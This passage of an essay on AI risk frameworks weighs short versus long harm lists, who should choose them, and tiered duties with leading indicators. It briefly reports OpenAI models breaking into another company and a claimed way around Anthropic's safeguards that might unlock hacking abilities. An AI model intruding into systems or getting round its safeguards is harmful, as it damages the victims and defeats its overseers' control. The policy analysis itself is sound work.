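The same shortage of staff is also the best argument for a short list, because a long one dilutes attention to the worst outcomes. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the most severe risks would receive attention "commensurate with their magnitude". A team that divides 1,000 hours equally can spend 250 on each of four risks but only 25 on each of forty, though it could choose to give some risks more time than others. A short list also doesn't guarantee that harm is prevented. Cyberattacks were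 one of only three dangers that OpenAI's framework tracked most closely, and OpenAI's models still broke into another company.

Some people go further and treat extinction as the only thing that matters. Silva and Oduro quote the physicist Max Tegmark, who was asked in 2023 about present dangers such as biometric surveillance and answered that other issues cease to matter once we are all extinct. That is true, but cancer would also cease to matter then, and we still treat it. Tegmark's point supports giving extinction a high priority, but it doesn't determine how many other harms a framework should cover.

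Critics of existential risk sometimes argue that guarding against everyday recklessness and misuse would also prevent catastrophes, so nobody needs to study them separately. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study catastrophes to learn which kinds of recklessness matter most, and that humanity might get only one chance to respond to a superintelligent system.

### Who should decide

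Developers know their systems best, but they choose their own obligations when they write the list of risks. Hugging Face suspected that the drafters of the European Code started from the large developers' categories because companies would accept them. Domino and Weedon think company lists also influence which risks the rest of society takes seriously.

Regulators answer to the public, at least indirectly, but they can decide badly too. In June 2026, after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, a US government order led the company to suspend access. Officials cited a way around the safeguards that might unlock hacking abilities, but Anthropic disputed this. According to Domino and Weedon, the government gave no clear process or standard of evidence. It later lifted the restrictions.

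Affected people notice harms that neither group would think of. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that Western lists leave out caste. Many Indians use initials to hide their caste, so a privacy rule about names has a different meaning in India. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the existential framing nor the usual list of immediate harms describes what AI could do in poorer countries, and mentions disinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's language models. As an example of how broad consultation can be, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a standard that lists taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates among the stakeholders in driverless cars.

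Nobody on that list represents future generations. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't overrule them. Such a commissioner can only guess what people in 2200 will want, but they will probably want to be able to change decisions that turn out badly. A commissioner for AI could therefore start by asking whether each large decision is reversible.

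The decision about which harms to cover is best split among three groups. Engineers can identify hazards, affected people can add the ones engineers miss, and elected governments can choose which ones carry duties. A developer should be free to add a harm to its list, but should not be able to remove one on its own.

### Designs in between

Governments could use separate instruments for separate harms, as in the layered approach, instead of choosing between one short list and one long one. Frontier rules would cover weapons and loss of control, while other regulators would handle discrimination or fraud. People who understand each harm would then regulate it. The weakness is that this leaves gaps in coverage. For example, no regulator has the job of noticing that a country is losing the ability to check its AI systems.

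Leading indicators could replace thresholds based on deaths. OpenAI's rules on AI that improves itself include an example. The highest level applies if AI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. It also applies as soon as a model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, which the company calls a leading indicator because it should appear before the acceleration. For epistemic harm, a government could track how long a false rumour persists after reliable sources correct it. Such indicators give warning while there is still time to act, but somebody has to show that they predict the harm, and a company can learn to improve the number without reducing the danger.

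A framework could also list many harms but attach strong duties to only some, as the European Code does. OpenAI does something similar with its "research categories", which sit below its tracked categories and cover dangers it promises to study and develop ways of measuring. This lower tier includes dangers as serious as nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because so much of the relevant information is secret. It doesn't include persuasion. When Mowshowitz asked OpenAI's model o3 to evaluate the company's reasoning, the answer was that persuasion should be at least a research category.

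Harms placed in a second tier could stay there indefinitely. A regulator could prevent this by setting a date for the first measurement and agreeing in advance on the indicator that would move a harm to the first tier. With those two additions, a wide list with unequal duties is the best of the three designs, because it recognizes that nobody can do everything but still requires every harm on the list to be monitored.

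Strong duties take a lot of resources to meet. OpenAI is rewriting its framework after the Hugging Face incident, and its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). No company could do that for forty harms. Sampling conversations to see how often a chatbot confirms delusions takes far fewer resources, and a large developer could reasonably do it every year. Governments would have to measure losses such as fading medical skills, because no developer can test a country's doctors.
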